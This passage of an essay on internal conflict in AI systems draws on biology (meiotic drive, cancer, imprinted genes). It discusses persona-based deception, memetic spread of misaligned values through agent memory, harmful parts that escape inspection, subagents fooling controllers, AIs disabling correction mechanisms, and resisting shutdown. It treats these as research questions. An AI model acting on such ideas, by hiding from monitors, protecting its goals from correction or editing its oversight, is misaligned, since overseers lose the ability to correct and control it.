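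People disagree more about whether anything besides the persona has goals. Marks and colleagues describe an "operating system view", in which the network only runs the simulation and any goals belong to the characters in it. The opposite view is that the network is a "shoggoth", an alien creature with its own goals that wears the Assistant as a mask and could take it off. There might also be another humanlike persona playing the Assistant, or a story in which a helpful Assistant later becomes corrupt without having planned to.

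The router view, an intermediate possibility, is that a simple mechanism might choose which persona to use, and that its choices could serve a goal no persona has. For example, it might keep switching until it finds a persona that holds the user's attention. It could also produce deception. Suppose one persona, Alice, knows about events through 2025 and another, Bob, only through 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to answer questions about them as Bob and all others as Alice. The system as a whole would be deceptive even though neither persona ever lied, so looking for a part with bad intentions would miss the deception.

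The available evidence counts against the extreme views but doesn't settle the question. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task that Claude likes and one it dislikes. In one version, the model continued the user's message with the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Before its Assistant training, the same model usually gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. The Assistant's preferences can therefore affect text that isn't in its voice. This could mean that the network has adopted those preferences as its own, or only that the Assistant's traits carry over to other characters. Outside conversations, trained models mostly continue documents much as untrained ones do, which is hard to reconcile with a hidden agent that always steers the output.

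### Do longer runs become less coherent?

If patterns compete during a run, longer runs might end less predictably. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something related. They usually gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into bias, which reflects how far its typical answer is from the right one, and variance, which reflects how much its answers differ between attempts. Then

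error-incoherence = variance / (bias² + variance)

Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 7 has an error-incoherence of 0, because its error is perfectly consistent. One that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half is right on average, so all its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1. If it answers 6 and 10 equally often, bias² and variance are both 4, and its error-incoherence is 0.5. (For multiple-choice questions, the paper mainly uses a version of the formula designed for probabilities.)

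The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Across these tasks, answers or errors varied more when the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the attempts at each science question into a longer half and a shorter half. Accuracy was similar in both halves, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer half. The software tasks showed the same pattern.

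This doesn't show that long reasoning causes the inconsistency. A short argument may support only one plausible answer, while longer arguments can support several, whichever model writes them. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also slightly reduced error-incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4. Averaging over several attempts reduced it too, as theory predicts. If bias² and variance are equal, averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to a tenth and lowers error-incoherence from 50% to about 9%.

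As Qwen3 models got larger, their errors became more consistent on easy questions but tended to become less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that the paper's measure is a fraction and so ignores how large the error is. A model that almost never fails could count as very incoherent, and a broken one that gives the same wrong answer every time counts as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that coherence stayed the same or improved as models got larger in most of the experiments. A reply on behalf of the researchers accepted that "coherence" was a confusing name for consistency between attempts, and that some of the writing had overstated what the results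 meant for alignment.

The main difficulty in using error-incoherence to study rival patterns is that it compares separate runs. For example, suppose an urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same color. The share of red balls settles down in any one run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 100%. If each use of an approach in a chain of thought similarly made the next use more likely, different attempts would settle on different approaches. Error-incoherence could then be high even though each attempt became more consistent as it went on.

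### Notes that outlast a run

Repetition loops and persona shifts normally disappear when the context ends. But many AI agents now have persistent memory, writing notes during one task and reading them during later ones. These notes last and vary, some are used more than others, and an agent that acts on an old note may write a new one like it. The usual conditions for selection can therefore be met, which weakens the argument that a single AI contains no reproducing units.

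*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes propagation, in which an agent retrieves a note with an error and acts on it, from reproduction, in which those actions shape a new note that also contains the error. Whether the error spreads depends on how many new notes each old one leads to and how often those notes keep the error. Suppose each note leads to an average of 1.2 new ones before the agent deletes it. If 80% of them keep the error, the number of faulty notes falls by 4% per generation and the error dies out. If 90% keep it, the number grows by 8% per generation and doubles in about nine generations.

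Errors can also persist without multiplying. *KEEPER* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly rewrite a single memory, and uses the term "self-consistency bias" for wrong claims that carry over from one version to the next.

Some systems select among notes by design. The method in *Selective Memory Retention for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) limits the number of notes and deletes those with the lowest scores. Notes score higher if they are specific, record a success and are often used. The last criterion could create a feedback loop, because use raises a note's score and a high score keeps the note available to be used again. In *From Reflection to Co-Evolution* (2026), the notes that survive selection guide later attempts, which then supply new candidate notes. The paper also reports experiments showing that a note about a failed action can make the agent more likely to choose that action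 again.

There is better evidence that notes influence behavior where they shouldn't. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models notes about a user's personality, such as a concern about costs, and then tasks to which those traits didn't apply. The notes made all eight models choose worse settings for their software tools, at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 for neutral notes. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, study a similar problem, in which notes from harmless tasks gradually affect unrelated tasks.

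Selection among notes can also favor the wrong ones even when no note has a goal. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of threats, warns that memory systems that keep whatever improves task performance tend to lose notes that matter for safety. Such a system may keep a note about a risky shortcut that helps every day and drop one about a rare danger because it has gone unused for months.

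The more serious worry is that notes could spread a motive. Redwood Research's *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values* uses "memetic spread" to mean that long-term memory makes an initially rare disposition more common or more potent. An AI could pass every test before its release and change later, as its notes accumulated. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers spread during use the most plausible way for current AIs to become consistently hostile to their developers. It still considers this quite unlikely, because current AIs aren't reliable or stealthy enough, or good enough at long-term planning.

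The experiments from 2025 and 2026 show that notes can persist and change behavior, and that systems can select among them. No experiment yet seems to have shown notes evolving traits that helped them survive at the expense of the agent's task. Someone could test this by giving an agent a mixture of useful notes and useless ones containing instructions to consult and preserve them, and then running it on hundreds of unrelated tasks. If the useless notes became more common only when the agent managed its own memory, that would be selection for self-preservation inside a single running system.

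## How do living bodies keep their own genes and cells in line?

A living body is as tightly coupled as any AI, but some of its parts reproduce. Its cells divide, and its genes pass to its offspring. Both can undergo natural selection in the full sense that Lewontin described, so writers on both sides of the AI debate cite them. Those who worry about internal selection point to cancer and to genes that spread even though they harm their carriers. Skeptics can answer that most bodies still work well for decades. Ågren, Arnqvist and Rowe (2024), in *The resolution of evolutionary conflicts within species*, took this as a sign that some processes must resolve or limit such conflicts. Biologists now understand several of these processes well enough to check whether a neural network has anything similar.

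### How a gene spreads by harming its carrier

Most animals carry two copies of each chromosome, one from each parent. During meiosis, which produces eggs and sperm, the two copies swap segments (recombination) and then separate, so each egg or sperm receives only one. If a mouse has two versions of a gene, each normally has a 50% chance of reaching any given offspring. With these even odds, a version can become more common only by luck or by helping its carriers or their relatives survive and reproduce.

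A meiotic driver is a piece of DNA that gets more than its 50%. One example is the t-haplotype, a block of linked genes on chromosome 17 of the house mouse. A male with one copy passes it to between 90% and 100% of his offspring, according to Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, in *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (2026). The mechanism appears to work like this:

1. While sperm are developing, genes in the t-haplotype make products that reach all of them and disrupt a protein that controls swimming.
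2. The t-haplotype also carries the gene for an altered form of that protein. This form stays inside the sperm that carry the t-haplotype and partly restores their swimming.
3. The other sperm swim badly, so sperm with the t-haplotype fertilize most of the eggs.

How much harm could the t-haplotype do and still spread? Suppose the population is stable, so each mouse leaves two offspring on average and an ordinary gene copy leaves one copy of itself. In a male, the t-haplotype reaches 90% of the two offspring and leaves 1.8 copies. In a female, where it has no such advantage, it leaves one. It spends half its time in each sex, for an average of 1.4. If carriers have a fraction c fewer offspring than other mice, the t-haplotype spreads from a low frequency when

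1.4(1 − c) > 1

A rare t-haplotype therefore stops spreading when its carriers leave about 29% fewer offspring. If they leave 20% fewer, it still becomes 12% more common each generation (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12) and doubles in about six generations. If males passed it to all their offspring, the limit would be 33%.

In real mice, much of the harm falls on animals with two copies, which die or are sterile, depending on the variant. These animals are very rare at first but become more common as the t-haplotype spreads, so it levels off before it takes over. If every mouse with two copies died and the t-haplotype did no other harm, 90% transmission in males would lead to two-thirds of adults carrying one copy. In wild populations, between zero and about 30% do, so other harmful effects probably limit its spread too.

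Such reproductive losses also depend on how a species lives. Suppose a mother conceives eight young but can only raise six. If a driver kills two of them early, she still raises six. In *The Ecological Theatre of Selfish Elements*, Schenkel, Patten and Ågren found that this kind of compensation, along with mating systems and population structure, can reduce or remove the losses that would otherwise limit several types of selfish element, including drivers that act in sperm.

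### How common drivers are

Presgraves and colleagues argue that biologists were wrong to regard drivers as curiosities for decades, because researchers have now found drive in almost every major group of complex organisms studied closely in the laboratory, including plants, fungi, insects, fish and mammals. In maize, for example, an abnormal form of chromosome 10 reaches about 70% to 83% of the offspring when the mother has one copy. About 6% of maize lines carry it.

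They expect the true number to be higher still, because drive is easy to miss. It may be weak, or affect a chromosome that carries no visible trait. Inheritance also looks fair when a driver is suppressed, or when it has spread to every member of a species and no rival version remains. *Selfish genetic elements* (2018) explains that crosses between populations often expose these hidden cases, because a hybrid can inherit a selfish element without the gene that suppressed it.

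Most genes in most species studied are still inherited fairly. The new evidence shows that drivers arise often, which makes it more important to explain why so few are active at any one time.

### Suppressors elsewhere in the genome

The biologist Egbert Leigh proposed an explanation in 1971. A driver harms its carriers, and nearly all their other genes share the harm but not the advantage. A mutation in any of those genes that restores fair inheritance therefore tends to spread. Leigh called this the parliament of genes, because a large majority prevails over a small faction.

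In the fruit fly *Drosophila simulans*, for example, a gene on the X chromosome called *Dox* disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome. When *Dox* is active, more than 80% of a male's offspring are daughters. This rarely happens, because a gene on another chromosome makes small pieces of RNA that silence *Dox*. The suppressor is itself an altered copy of *Dox*. Presgraves and colleagues report several other suppressors that arose from the genes they block.

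Scott and West (2019), in *Adaptation is maintained by the parliament of genes*, tested Leigh's idea with mathematical models and simulations. They considered genes that gain by distorting a trait, such as the ratio of sons to daughters. Greater distortion gives the gene a larger transmission advantage but harms its carrier more. A suppressor spreads if it reduces the carrier's fitness less than the distortion does. A suppressor that reduces fitness by 1% will therefore spread against a distortion that reduces it by 5%, but not against one that reduces it by 0.5%.

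Strong distorters therefore get suppressed, while weak ones survive but do little damage. Selection also tends to make weak distorters stronger, and many eventually become strong enough for suppressors to spread.

New distorters can do harm before a suppressor appears. For distorters strong enough to provoke suppression, Scott and West estimated the average distortion over evolutionary time as

kθρ_D / ((1 − θ)ρ_S)

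where k is the strength of a distorter, θ is the fraction of genes that would benefit from the distortion, and ρ_D and ρ_S are the rates at which each gene produces new distorters and suppressors. They estimated that about 4% of the genes in a human female would benefit from a bias toward daughters. If the two rates are equal, the average distortion is then only about 4% of full strength. The size of the genome makes no difference, because a larger genome produces more distorters and more suppressors in the same proportion.

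This is a strong result, but it does not cover every driver. Scott and West exclude drivers that gain by disabling rival sperm without changing any other trait, and the t-haplotype seems to be one of these. Despite extensive searches, no one has clearly identified a suppressor of the t-haplotype, and Presgraves and colleagues say it is unclear why suppressors evolve against some drivers and not others. *Ancient gene drives* (2019) calls the survival of such drivers a paradox, because in theory a driver should either take over or disappear, yet some have apparently stayed at stable frequencies for hundreds of thousands of years. Even when most genes would benefit from a suppressor, it can't spread until a mutation produces it.

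Recombination, the swapping of segments between paired chromosomes, provides another defense. It can separate the genes that disable sperm from the one that protects them, which can create a chromosome that disables the sperm carrying it. The t-haplotype avoids this because it contains five inversions, long stretches of DNA in reversed order, that prevent it from recombining with a normal chromosome. But the inversions also make it hard for selection to remove harmful mutations inside them without removing the driver too, and the t-haplotype has accumulated many.

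### Starting from a single cell

Cells have even more opportunity than genes to compete within a body, since they divide throughout its life. The main protection is that nearly every animal starts as one fertilized egg. Its cells are all copies of that egg, so at first they have no genetic differences for selection to act on. In the Price equation, the covariance between a trait and success is zero if the trait doesn't vary.

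Bourke (2023), in *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, argues that this close kinship explains why the first many-celled organisms probably had no conflict when they evolved. Ant and bee colonies began as families whose members had different genes, and they probably had conflicts from the start, such as over who would replace the queen. Mutations later create differences even in a body made of identical cells, and Bourke argues that something has to keep the resulting conflicts in check for the body to remain a stable individual.

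*Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* (2025) lists policing and a division of labor in reproduction as two further mechanisms that align the parts of a collective. In most animals, only the cells that produce eggs and sperm can contribute to the next generation, so a mutant liver cell may produce billions of descendants, but they all die with the body.

Cancer shows what happens when these protections fail. A cell line starts dividing without restraint, and selection then favors those of its descendants that ignore signals to die, obtain more nutrients or escape the immune system. Each cancer usually has to evolve these abilities from scratch, because its improvements disappear when the patient dies. (There are rare exceptions, including a cancer that has been spreading from dog to dog for thousands of years.)

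Mutations alone don't explain who gets cancer. By the age of 60, an estimated 100 billion of a person's cells carry cancer-associated mutations, according to the episode notes for the Champalimaud Foundation's *What Really Causes Cancer?* (2026). That is about one cell in 300, yet most people of that age don't have cancer. James DeGregori, a biologist interviewed by the foundation, emphasizes the surrounding tissue. The same mutation can be a disadvantage to a cell in young tissue and an advantage in old tissue. In the replicator equation, the difference in success between mutant and normal cells would change sign between young and old tissue.

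Selection among whole animals can strengthen the defenses. A blue whale has about 10 million times as many cells as a mouse but doesn't get more cancer, so the risk per cell must be far lower. This fits Taylor's argument that anything that lives the way a whale does must spend resources on controlling its parts. But selection is much weaker at ages that few animals reach in the wild, which helps explain why the defenses fail more often in old age.

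### Conflicts that never end

Some conflicts continue without either side winning. *Our Bodies Are Not Machines* (Ågren and Patten, 2026) describes one such conflict among the genes that control fetal growth in mammals. Many of these genes are imprinted, meaning only the copy from one particular parent is active. Copies from the father tend to promote growth, and copies from the mother tend to restrain it. The difference arises because a mother's later offspring will carry her genes but may have a different father.

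Genes on opposing sides become active together, which makes them look coordinated. Ågren and Patten compare them to a robber and a policeman who turn up at the same bank. Over many generations each side has evolved to push harder against the other, and Ågren and Patten expect this to make abnormal growth more likely. Pushes of +1 and −1 cancel out, as do pushes of +10 and −10, but if one side loses a tenth of its strength, the first pair is off by 0.1 and the second by 1.

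Internal conflict might go so far that a body stops being an individual. In *Major Reversions in Evolutionary Individuality*, a talk at Macquarie University in December 2024, Patten called this a major reversion because it would undo the process that once joined independent units into a whole. The body could stay physically intact while its traits became "compromises of competing sub-agents".

Patten proposed two measures of how unified a collective is. Trait unity reflects how far the parts differ in the strategy best for each, and fitness unity reflects how much harm their conflict could do. If a large change in a trait hardly affects survival, the parts can have very different optima for it without endangering the whole, but a small difference over a vital trait might be dangerous. Patten presented major reversions as a neglected theoretical possibility and suggested ways to look for them.

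According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Paradox of the Organism*, a book edited by Ågren and Patten, one contributor argues that "conflict" between levels of an organism is only a metaphor, and that selfish parts such as cancers should count as separate from the organism. On that view, a tumor is more like a parasite than a part of the body. This affects whether a body with cancer is evidence that a unified agent can break up into subagents.

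### Testing the comparison with gradient descent

Elmore compares meiotic drive with gradient hacking and treats meiosis as a kind of government. Recombination keeps changing which genes are inherited together, so groups of genes that gain at the expense of the rest tend to break up. Over time, the only reliable way for a gene to spread is to contribute to a healthy organism. Elmore calls recombination the main technology for aligning genes and acknowledges that gradient descent has no direct equivalent. In this comparison, a circuit that happens to resist updates resembles a meiotic driver, while a model that deliberately protects its goals is closer to a cancer evading the immune system.

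The comparison with drivers fails because circuits don't spread the way drivers do. Two versions of a gene compete for one place in each sperm, and a driver wins more often than it should. A network parameter has only one value at a time, so no versions compete for its place, and the network has no offspring for a circuit to spread through. A circuit that training can't reach persists without spreading. A harmful circuit that survives by sharing weights with a useful one seems to me more like the harmful mutations trapped inside the t-haplotype's inversions, which persist because selection can't separate them from something that spreads.

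In the mouse example, a gene's 40% gain in transmission outweighed a 20% disadvantage to its carrier. Gradient descent has no counterpart to that gain, because it adjusts each part only according to its effect on the loss. The absence of recombination also matters less in gradient descent, because a gradient estimates every parameter's separate contribution in one step, whereas recombination exposes a gene to selection in many different combinations over many generations.

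Reinforcement learning is closer to the biological case because two habits that always occur together receive the same credit, much like two genes that recombination never separates.

Arms races like the one between imprinted genes are also less likely in a network. If two opposing circuits grew from ±1 to ±10, they would still cancel, so the loss wouldn't fall, and weight decay would penalize the larger weights. Gradient descent also doesn't depend on a mutation to produce a suppressor, because it adjusts every parameter at once to reduce the same loss. But it stops when training stops, whereas selection for a suppressor continues as long as the driver does harm.

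Despite these differences, a network, like a genome, may still contain a harmful part that has no visible effect. In the earlier two-part model, gradient descent left some of the harmful part in place once the other part had canceled its effect. If developers later removed neurons to make such a network smaller, or merged its weights with those of another model, they might lose the canceling part and keep the harmful one. Researchers could look for such cases by disabling circuits one at a time and checking whether new unwanted behavior appears, much as biologists find hidden drivers by crossing populations.

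A fresh start is also useful in language models. A model that begins every conversation with the same weights and an empty context resembles a body that begins from one cell, because variations from the last run are gone. An agent that keeps its notes between runs has no such bottleneck. Its notes can also be copied with changes, so they resemble genes more closely than parameters do. A note with an instruction to delete other notes would be a better counterpart to the t-haplotype than any circuit, since it would make up a larger share of the remaining notes even if the agent's work got worse.

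Biology gives less reason to expect that an AI would develop adequate defenses on its own. Elmore points out that most complex species that have lost meiosis arose recently, which suggests that older ones died out. Fair meiosis and resistance to cancer are common today partly because lineages without them failed. A single AI has no population of failed predecessors, and its training can prepare it only for conflicts that affect the loss during training.

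## Could central control keep a self-modifying AI unified?

An AI that could read and edit its own parameters might defend itself against harmful parts more directly than an animal, which can't rewrite a harmful gene in all its cells. Central control, any mechanism by which the whole system monitors, rewards, edits or removes its parts, could then take over from the shared gradient once training ends.

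### The case for control

A self-modifying AI could inspect any of its parts, because every parameter is a number. It could copy a goal from one part to another without error, delete a part that worked against the rest, and return to a saved version if an edit went wrong. Exact copying is an advantage over biology, because a program can compare two copies number by number and correct any difference before selection acts on it.

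Current models already have some of these abilities. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion parameters edited its own weights, tested the edits and repaired a damaged copy of itself. Smaller models either made no edit or broke themselves. This is good evidence that a model can do useful work on its own weights, but damage is easier to find than a part with its own goal, because damage makes the model perform worse, while such a part might do its job well in every test.

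Exact copying also offers only limited protection. Copying a whole network copies any harmful part inside it. To copy only a goal, the controller must know which parameters hold it, and the goal's meaning may depend on the rest of the network. An AI could preserve the goal "keep private data private" exactly and still behave differently if another part of the network changed what the AI counts as private.

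Inspection can even cause internal selection. Suppose an AI contains 1,000 harmful parts, 10 of which inspection can never detect, and each inspection has a 20% chance of finding and removing each of the other 990. After 30 inspections, about one detectable part remains, along with all 10 undetectable ones. The AI is much safer than before, but about 90% of its remaining harmful parts are undetectable, so another 30 inspections would remove almost nothing.

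### Why a designer might build parts with different goals

Deleting troublesome parts is an option only if the AI can do without them. *Subsystem Alignment* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2018) considers why a capable agent might end up with parts that work against each other. The title is their name for the problem of preventing this.

One reason is that big tasks need to be divided. An AI that builds houses might give one part the job of designing stairs. If that part's only goal is good stairs, it might design a staircase that leaves no room for bedrooms. Its goal should be stairs that suit the house as a whole, but giving it the full goal of building a good house would put a second house-builder inside the first, and dividing the task would save no work.

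The AI could instead give the part a simpler stand-in for the whole goal, such as a score from the rest of the system. The part can then raise its score by designing better stairs or by convincing the rest of the system that it has. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this with an agent in which one subsystem forms beliefs and another uses those beliefs to judge how well it is doing. If the second subsystem becomes much more capable than the first, the second may do best by fooling the first. They concede that real subsystems are unlikely to be such distinct agents, but they advise against designs that depend on the AI being able to outsmart its own parts.

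The problem is harder when the AI doesn't know how to solve something and has to search for a solution. It tries many candidates and keeps what works, and the best candidate may be a learned inner optimizer. That optimizer has to work on a simpler problem than the AI's original one, or it would save no effort. Its objective will therefore tend to only approximate the AI's goal, such as looking for red things when the goal is to find doors. Demski and Garrabrant thought the problem might be manageable for parts that people design completely and for subgoals that an AI sets explicitly, but nobody chooses the objective of an optimizer found by search.

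The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that part of this argument seems to assume that subagents have long-term goals. A subagent that designs stairs, runs for ten minutes and can only produce a drawing has little to gain from deceiving anyone. This objection is strong where the controller sets such limits, but weaker for search, which may keep a candidate with longer-term aims if it scores well.

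In either case, the controller needs a measure of each part's performance, and choosing the parts with the highest scores also selects for errors that raise scores. This is one form of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable when it is used as a target. Suppose each score is the sum of a part's true usefulness and an independent measurement error, and both follow bell curves with the same spread. A part that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points more useful than average.

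In 2015, Taylor proposed a partial remedy called quantilization. The controller starts with a set of candidates it has reason to trust and picks one at random from, say, the highest-scoring tenth. If the measure overrates the trusted candidates by 0.01 on average, it can overrate the chosen ones by at most 0.1 on average. Picking from the top hundredth raises that limit to 1. But an AI that redesigns itself has no special reason to keep this restraint, since dropping it would appear to improve the results.

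### The controller is also a part

The controller is a computation inside the AI, so it can develop faults like any other part. A second controller could check the first, but something would then have to check the second. Lenat stopped this regress in Eurisko with a small layer of code that the other rules couldn't modify. That works as long as the fixed layer is simple enough to get right and the other parts can't bypass it. If those parts keep improving, a fixed controller may eventually fall behind them. If the controller improves too, the AI needs some way to check those improvements.

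A controller that can't understand a part could watch how it behaves, but Demski and Garrabrant show that this can prove little. Suppose a program must print 1 forever, and a single 0 would be a catastrophe. Some programs print 1 for a long time before they print a 0. To be certain that a program never will, the controller would have to watch it for at least as long as the slowest program of the same length takes to print its first 0. As programs get longer, this waiting time grows faster than any function a computer can calculate.

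A closely related number is known for very small Turing machines, which are simple mathematical models of a computer. Among machines that use two symbols and eventually stop, the longest run is 107 steps for machines with four internal states and 47,176,870 steps for machines with five. Observation alone therefore can't give certainty about anything as large as a neural network. This is a worst case, and most programs aren't built to wait before they fail. A controller could also accept only parts whose code it can prove safe, but it would then have to reject any powerful part that it found by search and couldn't understand.

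Saved versions don't solve the problem either. An AI that is improving itself is supposed to differ from its earlier versions, so something has to classify which differences are faults. The current controller does this, and if the controller itself has changed, it may accept that change.

Much depends on how the AI judges edits to its own goals. Suppose it rates outcomes from 0 to 9 and considers an edit that would make it rate everything 9. The edit looks perfect by the ratings the AI would give afterward, but terrible by its present standard, because the AI would no longer have any reason to do useful work. In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed agents that judge such edits by their present standard. An agent of this kind would have a reason to protect its goals, which is perhaps the best argument that a self-modifying AI could stay stable. But it would need to represent those goals explicitly,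 and its other parts would have to be unable to alter them.

### Would rival parts merge?

The parts might also unite without a controller, if conflict harms them enough. Economists often model an agent with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), Wentworth argued that a committee is sometimes a better model. Suppose an agent prefers pizza with pepperoni or mushrooms to plain pizza, and likes both toppings together best. If it has only one topping, it refuses to swap it for the other even for a small bonus, so it isn't indifferent between them. The agent acts like a committee in which one member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and each can veto any change.

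Wentworth argued that a committee of this kind can represent any consistent preferences, meaning preferences that never lead an agent to trade in a circle. If there are finitely many outcomes, a finite committee is enough. Wentworth's main real example was a market, whose behavior depends on which traders are rich as well as on current prices. The traders won't spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so the market has no preference between different distributions of it.

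The result shows that the agent's behavior can be described as that of a committee, but not that the agent contains separate members. Similarly, the Price equation can describe learning without showing that anything competes.

Wentworth later concluded that such a committee would tend not to last. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, argued that its members could gain by agreeing in advance to give up some of their vetoes. They imagine themselves, as John and David, sharing a pizza and valuing three of the toppings like this:

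| Topping | Value to David | Value to John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they can't get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy.

Suppose that half the time they start with mushroom and are offered anchovy in exchange, and the other half they start with anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, the pizza is worth an average of 2 to David and 1.5 to John. If both give up their vetoes, the averages rise to 2.5 and 2. They now act as if they shared one ranking, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom last.

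If they start with anchovy 80% of the time, David would give it up too often under this deal, and his average would fall from 2.6 to 2.2. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery. John gives up his veto for certain, while David gives up his with a probability of one in four. They still end up with anchovy 80% of the time, but pepperoni replaces mushroom the other 20%. David's average rises from 2.6 to 2.8, and John's from 1.2 to 1.4.

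The argument needs several assumptions:

1. The members expect the same offers. If they disagree, they may not find a lottery that both like, although they could perhaps make up for this with bets or insurance.
2. They think ahead when they make the deal. In the example, they do this even though they later judge each swap only by the next pizza. This is less odd if a designer or gradient descent sets their preferences in advance.
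3. The deal can adapt. If an unpopular topping might later be worth trading for a better one, its value changes with time and new information.
4. Bargaining doesn't break down over how to divide the gains.
5. Something enforces the deal. In the lottery example, one member regrets it whichever way the draw goes. If David keeps his veto, John's average falls to 1, and if David loses it, his own average falls to 2.2.

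A controller that can edit both members could meet the last condition by deleting the vetoes. Both members would then have to trust the controller instead of each other.

Even a successful merger might not produce the AI that its developers wanted. The combined goal would reflect each part's goal and bargaining power. If one part had a harmful goal, the merger could give that goal some permanent influence.

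Unity could also remove a safety feature. Wentworth and Lorell wrote partly in response to Elliot Thornley, who had proposed using incomplete preferences to make AIs easier to shut down. An AI with no preference between running for a short time and a long time would have little reason to resist or seek shutdown. If the merger argument is right, such an AI could have a reason to modify itself to have a preference.

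### Why parts might stay in a coalition

Richard Ngo's *Coalitional agency* suggests why an AI's goals might not converge on a single one. Bostrom had pointed out that an AI with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it keeps that goal. The AI therefore has a reason to prevent changes that would abandon its existing goals. This might stop the process Ngo had predicted, in which AIs fit their goals into an increasingly simple system as they become more intelligent, until perhaps only one goal remains.

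In 2025 Ngo developed this into a sketch of a theory in which agents at many scales, from goals within a mind to whole countries, are coalitions of smaller agents. Because the biggest obstacle to one goal is often another goal, Ngo expects goals that can learn from experience to develop ways of avoiding or winning such conflicts.

On this view, the main obstacle to a merger is trust. Suppose two parts can choose between a plan worth 10 to the first and nothing to the second, a plan worth 10 to the second and nothing to the first, and a compromise worth 8 to each. A single leader who took both parts' interests into account would choose the compromise. But if the first part became the leader, it could choose the plan that gives it 10 and the second part nothing. If keeping both vetoes means extra negotiation that reduces the compromise to 7 each, the second part should still keep its veto unless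 it is at least 87.5% sure that the leader would keep its promise to compromise.

One critic thought such coalitions would be unstable because the parts might choose a leader at random. In this example, each part would average only 5 if the leader ignored the other part. Ngo agreed that coalitions can collapse, much as countries can become dictatorships, but replied that countries that avoid dictatorship tend to overtake those that don't. That reply depends on competition between countries, and a single AI controlled by one of its parts might have no better-organized rival to overtake it.

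Neither side has a theory that predicts whether the parts of a real network would merge. *Hierarchical Agency* argues that AI safety still lacks a good mathematical description of agents made of agents. Such a description should treat the whole and its parts as the same kind of thing, so a model in which agents vote and produce a contract isn't enough.

### What an outer test does

Ngo's point about countries is an example of a more general mechanism, which Gwern explores in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*. The essay starts with the economist Ronald Coase's puzzle of why managers allocate resources by command within firms if markets are so good at allocating them. A cleaning contractor, for example, assigns work to its janitors rather than auctioning it among them every morning.

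Gwern answers that commands and markets do different jobs. Inside a firm, managers plan with quick, detailed measures, such as the number of daily users. These measures can mislead, and a department can learn to score well on them without earning anything. Bankruptcy is slow and reveals almost nothing about what went wrong, but a firm can't avoid it indefinitely by reporting good numbers to itself.

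Learning only from bankruptcy would be extremely inefficient, because a firm would get one bit of feedback for perhaps billions of decisions. AI researchers face the same trade-off. In a standard exercise, a program has to balance a pole on a moving cart. A method that builds a model of the cart and plans with it can learn this in as few as 10 attempts, while methods that don't trace the effects of each action can struggle to learn it in 10,000. But the planning method is practical only for quite simple problems.

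DeepMind combined the two levels when it trained a population of 30 agents to play capture the flag. Each agent learned quickly from internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. A slower process, based only on who won, replaced weaker agents with altered copies of better ones, including their internal rewards. An agent that learned to collect points while its team kept losing would eventually be replaced.

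Gwern suggests that pain plays a similar role within a single body. Researchers once built gloves and socks for people who couldn't feel pain, to warn them of dangerous heat or pressure. The patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The researchers then added electric shocks, but some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. A self-modifying AI would be in much the same position if it could edit the system meant to correct it.

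An AI without competitors would still face some external tests. If it overestimated the strength of steel, its bridges would fall down. But with enough resources, it could survive its mistakes for a long time. An AI that controlled most of the world's resources and wasted 1% of what it had left each year would still have about half of them after 69 years.

These tests also reveal much more about an AI's beliefs than about its goals. A bridge stands or falls for the same physical reasons whatever its builder wants, so an AI's goals could drift a long way without causing any failure that it would recognize. Bankruptcy also improves an economy partly because other firms replace the ones that fail, whereas a single AI that failed completely would leave no better version to replace it.

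The AI could create its own outer test by running many versions of a part and keeping those that score best. But the controller could change the scoring, and selecting among versions would bring back the Darwinian competition that a single AI was supposed to avoid. People could provide a more independent test, as long as they could still inspect the AI, retrain it or shut it down against its wishes.

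### A model that chose its own reward

*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) describes a small experiment from October 2026 in which a model chose the rewards that selected its own behavior. Zhong trained Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model from Alibaba, on 2,400 prompts. Most concerned the model itself, including questions about its feelings and the risks of AI, and others were moral dilemmas. After each answer, the model chose a reward from 0 to 9 without being given any criteria, and GRPO used that number to train it. The rating itself earned a reward only for being a valid number, so training didn't directly reward the model for being generous.

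Zhong used two prompts to ask the model for the reward and ran each 30 times. In the "autonomy" prompt, Zhong told the model that it was really undergoing reinforcement learning and could use the chance to shape itself, then asked what reward it wanted to give itself. In the "grading" prompt, Zhong asked only what reward the model would give its response.

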